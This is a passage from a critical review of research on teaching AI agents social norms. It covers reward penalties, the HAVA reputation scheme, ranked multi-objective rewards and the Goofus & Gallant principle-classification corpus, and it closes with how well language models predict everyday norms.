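Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their method has the lowest violations and needs no retraining of the agent. But on these totals the penalty seems the better trade-off, because it removes most of the extra violations and loses two points, while shaping at α = 0.5 loses fourteen. The comparison is a little unfair to shaping, because each shaped agent targets only one kind of violation. At α = 1, the agent steered away from killing scores 50 on killing, compared with 102 for the agent trained with the penalty. Nahian's group had warned that sums of rewards are hard to tune, but subtraction still works on steps where the task reward is zero.

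*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) keeps the method of multiplying the task reward but corrects its flaws. The agent has a reputation w between 0 and 1, which drops as soon as it breaks a norm and recovers gradually while it follows the norms. A positive task reward r becomes w × r, and a negative one becomes (2 − w) × r, so as the agent's reputation falls, its rewards shrink toward zero and its penalties grow to up to double. A violation on an unrewarded step still has a penalty, because the lower reputation reduces later rewards.

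The agent's best choice depends heavily on how quickly its reputation recovers after a violation. In one small grid world, the agent can reach its goal by walking across a lawn, which the norms forbid, or by going around it. When reputation recovers in four steps, the most direct route across the lawn is worth 86 and the route around it is worth 67. When recovery takes nine steps, the direct route is worth −8 and the route around is still worth 67. Because w never exceeds 1, the agent gets no bonus for good deeds. For example, a clerk trained this way would help customers only if the norms treated ignoring them as a violation.

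HAVA also blocks any action that would break a written safety or legal rule, but the agent can still break the social norms HAVA learns from data if the task reward makes up for the penalty. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, aim to guarantee that a learning agent puts the more important value first. They give each value its own reward function and rank the values. The agent should do as well as possible on the highest value, then as well as possible on the next without sacrificing the first, and so on. They use linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, to find weights that turn the ranking into a single reward that an ordinary learning agent can train on.

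Suppose a clerk can either help three customers and stamp seven forms, or help nobody and stamp ten. If helping ranks above stamping, the first policy should score higher. With a weight of k on each customer helped and 1 on each form, the policies are worth 3k + 7 and 10, so the first scores higher for any k above 1. No such k exists for GG-pos and GG-mix, because their normative reward is zero whenever the task reward is zero.

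Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with an autonomous vehicle that has to balance safety, comfort and achievement (reaching its own objective). The vehicle behaves differently depending on how they rank the three.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, prefer this design to methods that blend moral and task rewards, because separate reward functions can represent different moral reasons. However, they object to the fixed ranking. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. They also object to counting achievement as a moral value, because it can rank above some of the others, and the agent will then sometimes choose its own success over a moral consideration.

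The guarantee also depends on having a correct reward function for each value. Nahian's group wanted to get these functions from stories, but a classifier that scores avoiding a team meeting above joining it would not provide a correct one.

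## From acceptable or not to named principles

The comic-strip classifier labels an action normative or non-normative, but it does not identify the norm. *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, the group's 2022 preprint, gives two reasons for doing so. Norms rarely divide behaviour neatly into good and bad in every context, and a two-way label makes the classifier's mistakes hard to explain or correct. The researchers had already met the second problem in their text-game experiments, when the classifier rated walking south as worse than shooting robbers and they had only the two scores to help explain why. A label such as "caution" would at least have suggested where the model went wrong.

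### What counts as a principle

The group defines a normative principle as a specific tenet that guides socially normative behaviour, such as "be polite to others". A value is something broader that people care about, such as health or comfort.

Moral Stories, a dataset of 12,000 short stories by crowd workers, includes situation-specific rules such as "You should return a jar of sugar once borrowed". That rule is clear about sugar but doesn't cover a borrowed ladder. The principle "Be responsible" covers both, but an agent has to work out what responsibility requires. The group prefers general principles mainly because it is easier to train a classifier on a short, fixed list.

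In the preprint, the group also criticises Delphi, the model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, for judging everyday situations without naming the principle behind the judgement. The group adds that Delphi often makes biased decisions because its training data came partly from Reddit. This second criticism is weaker because the group did not test Delphi for bias.

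### Predicting principles in 2022

To get named principles for the strip, the group gave crowd workers four jobs. Some judged whether each panel showed acceptable behaviour. Others described the picture in short sentences without guessing at anyone's thoughts, and a third set corrected the descriptions. A fourth set wrote, in their own words, which principle the panel upheld or violated, without knowing which boy it showed. They had a list of examples, from "respect" to "don't eat food off the ground", but could write anything.

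The group collected 900 annotations and discarded those that conflicted with the strip's own labels, which left 772 comics. They then sorted the free-text answers into categories, first separately and then together until they agreed. This produced 16 categories, and they cut the rarest to leave 13.

For a second version, they merged similar principles, leaving 8. The preprint explains only some of the mergers, but the rest can be worked out from the class sizes. They merged assistiveness into cooperation, and caution, patience and attentiveness into sensibleness. They also merged politeness into humility, which is odd because a person can be polite without being humble.

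Two models were trained on 617 comics and tested on the other 155. One used only text, with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The other also used the picture. Both received the scene description, the strip's text and a marker for whether the boy upheld or violated the principle. The table shows how often each model's first answer was right. The last row is calculated from the preprint's class sizes.

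| | 13 principles | 8 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 32.3% | 34.8% |
| Image-and-text model | 27.1% | 33.5% |
| Human participants | 13.9% | 23.5% |
| Always choosing the commonest principle | 17.4% | 20.0% |

The group calls the models' performance relatively poor, though both models learned something. With 13 principles, the text-only model gets 50 comics right, compared with 27 for a program that always answers "friendliness". With the principles merged into 8, the model gets 54 right, compared with 31 for a program that always answers "sensibleness". Merging the principles made the test easier but left the model's lead at 23 comics.

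### Did the models outperform people?

The preprint concludes that the models beat humans on every average. Each participant read five comics as text and ranked the three most fitting principles for each. In the 13-principle version, the participants saw only 13 different comics, one per principle, and 25 people judged each one. (The preprint's human average of 13.9% seems to be a slip, because its 13 separate scores average 16.3%.)

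Participants saw only one comic per principle, so one odd comic can give a principle a very low score. None of the 25 participants chose "cleanliness" first for the cleanliness comic, and only one put it in the top three. People know what cleanliness is, so the comic was probably a poor example or had a strange label. The text-only model's score for cleanliness is based on 21 comics, and it got 11 of them right.

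The mix of comics also favours the models. Always giving the same answer scores 7.7% on the participants' 13 comics but can score 17.4% on the models' 155. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because the text-only model still averages 29.7% when every principle counts equally, compared with the participants' 16.3%.

I think the training matters more. The model was trained on 617 comics sorted into the researchers' own categories, whereas participants had only the category names and had to guess where the researchers drew the line between "cooperation" and "assistiveness". A fairer test would show participants some labelled examples first and then give people and models the same comics. The experiment shows that a model can learn this group's categories better than untrained participants can guess them, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model understands norms better than people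 do.

### One scene, several principles

One panel shows two boys at a salad bar. One is on crutches, and the other smiles as he puts salad on the first boy's plate. His action could fit more than one principle, because he is helping someone who has trouble carrying a plate, cooperating with him to get lunch, and being friendly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all readers answer "assistiveness", 30% "friendliness" and 20% "cooperation". Two readers picked at random give the same answer with probability

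0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

So if one reader's answer becomes the official label, other readers will score 38% on average, even though nobody has misunderstood the scene. The best possible classifier would always give the most popular answer, "assistiveness", and score 50%.

Some labels may still be better than others. "Assistiveness" explains the crutches, which are presumably in the picture for a reason. The strip's other panel might also help, since the contrast between the two boys in the same situation usually makes the lesson clear, but the annotators worked from single panels. Even a clear lesson about helping doesn't make "friendly" false. A single correct label exists only if the question is which principle matters most, and reasonable people can disagree about that. The preprint partly accepts this, noting that several principles may reasonably apply to one situation and that participants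 may choose "friendliness" when nothing else seems right.

### The 2024 corpus

The group added to these labels in its next paper, which it presented at a machine learning conference in 2024. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin et al., 2025) combines the 1,387 panel texts from the earlier work with 819 images, all from 2001 or later because older images are of lower quality. Each illustrated panel has the two-way label, a written description of the scene, and two principles (a best and a second best).

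This time the principles came from an existing taxonomy of 54 human values. The group ran the taxonomy's prediction model on the strip and kept the 27 values it detected. This makes the distinction between values and principles less clear. For example, the list in Harrison's slides, *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)*, includes "have a comfortable life", which is a goal, and it is hard to see how a boy in a comic could violate it.

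The group first asked 150 crowd workers to label 400 panels. Three workers saw each panel, and each picked three principles. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.54. Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement were 10%, for example, a kappa of 0.54 would mean that workers actually agreed about 59% of the time. The group found that principles mean different things to different people and that one action can fit several. The resulting labels were too scattered to train on easily, so the researchers turned to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model:

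1. One worker described each picture, and a second added anything missing.
2. GPT-4o received the description, the strip's text and whether the boy followed or violated a norm. It chose two principles and explained each choice, and it could suggest a new principle if none on the list fitted.
3. The researchers ran this five times per panel and kept the most frequent answers.
4. People reviewed a sample of the results.

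In the first review of 50 panels, reviewers agreed with at least one of GPT-4o's two principles 91% of the time. In a second review of 100 panels, they agreed with at least one 93% of the time and with both 61% of the time.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the reviewers saw GPT-4o's answers before giving their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community discussions, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly. Scoring a model against these labels also made its performance look better. Reviewers choosing principles could easily be influenced in the same way. In the salad-bar scene, a reviewer who would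 have said "be helpful" may well accept "be polite" if GPT-4o has already suggested it.

The group could have checked GPT-4o against the 400 panels that people had labelled unaided, but the paper reports no such comparison.

### Results on the corpus

The paper's two tasks are to decide whether a panel is normative and to name its principle. In the principle task, "strict" scoring accepts only the best principle, while "relaxed" scoring accepts either of the two principles. Each row gives the most accurate model of its kind.

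| Task | Input | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative or not | Image | 72.3% | 0.42 |
| Normative or not | Text | 72.9% | 0.44 |
| Normative or not | Image and text | 76.8% | 0.53 |
| Principle, strict | Strip's text | 52.9% | 0.37 |
| Principle, strict | Strip's text and scene | 52.3% | 0.36 |
| Principle, relaxed | Strip's text | 74.8% | 0.64 |
| Principle, relaxed | Strip's text and scene | 74.8% | 0.64 |

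The image models use a Vision Transformer, a network pretrained on pictures, and the text models use BERT. Both principle models also receive the marker for followed or violated.

Al Nahian and colleagues state that the test set has 164 panels, but the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of panels only if it has 155. With 155 panels, adding images to text gains six panels over the best text model, which could easily be due to chance. The two strict principle scores differ by one panel, which is very weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that long scene descriptions distract the model from what matters, though they may be right.

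Strict accuracy rose from 32.3% in 2022 to 52.9%, even though the number of principles to choose from grew from 13 to 27, but the labels also changed. The earlier model had to predict what various strangers wrote, as sorted by the researchers, while the new one has to predict what GPT-4o chose most often in five attempts. A single model's choices are probably more consistent, and therefore easier to learn, whether or not they are right.

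The new model also does badly on rare principles. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and here appears to weight every principle equally, is only 19%. The paper doesn't break the test set down by principle, so readers can't calculate how a model that always chose the most common principle would score.

Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus is small. They also acknowledge that normative and non-normative are coarse categories, which is why they added the principles. They thank *Highlights* for permission to use and release the data, but the paper has no download link and there appears to be no public copy, so other researchers can't easily check GPT-4o's labels or relabel the panels.

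### How Harrison presented the work

Harrison presented the method on 19 September 2024 in a tutorial titled "Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o", part of the University of Kentucky's *CCS/ITSRCI Seminar Series on AI in Practice* (2024). According to its abstract, explicit information about values is scarce, and the tutorial would cover the whole process, from cleaning the data to extracting values with GPT-4o.

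The slides include samples of GPT-4o's reasoning. In one, Goofus suggests that having company shouldn't stop a boy called A.J. from playing. GPT-4o classifies this as a violation of politeness because it shows little consideration for others. That reading is sensible, and it is more useful than "non-normative" to someone trying to find out why a system flagged the remark. Still, the term "value alignment" overstates what the process does, which is to produce labelled stories. The group has not reported training an agent on the named principles, and the agents in its text games used only the two-way classifier.

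### Recent language models

A small corpus for training BERT may no longer be needed if GPT-4o can label the strip. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) is the closest recent test. It tested five models on 30 short stories and 30 four-panel comic strips. The models had to name the norm in each, say who it applied to, and answer questions about violations, praise and punishment. GPT-4o got 98.75% of the answers right on the stories and 92.5% on the comic strips.

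This is much higher than anything in the principle experiments because the test uses five familiar norms, including not littering and knocking before entering a room. Each norm applies to a specific situation, so it is obvious which one a story about dropping litter involves. The models did worst when a character punished bystanders for failing to punish someone else.

Language models are also very good at predicting what Americans consider appropriate. For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used an earlier survey in which 555 Americans rated the appropriateness of 555 combinations of behaviour and setting, such as laughing at a job interview. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings with a smaller error than any participant. As in the 2022 preprint, though, the tasks differed, because the model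 predicted an average and the participants gave their own ratings.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7 out of 9, while people rated it 6.4, presumably because they were thinking of hymns and prayers. A second language model checking the first one's labels might therefore miss many of its errors.

The results are different outside the United States. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared estimates from four newer models with survey ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. For a typical scenario, they also predicted only weakly which societies were more accepting, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did much better on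 kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper.

A carefully chosen local source could still add something here, but *Goofus & Gallant* teaches American norms, which the models already predict well. Eriksson and colleagues found that writing the prompt in the local language helped only modestly. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models recovered the difference between the two countries' answers, whether prompted in English or Arabic.
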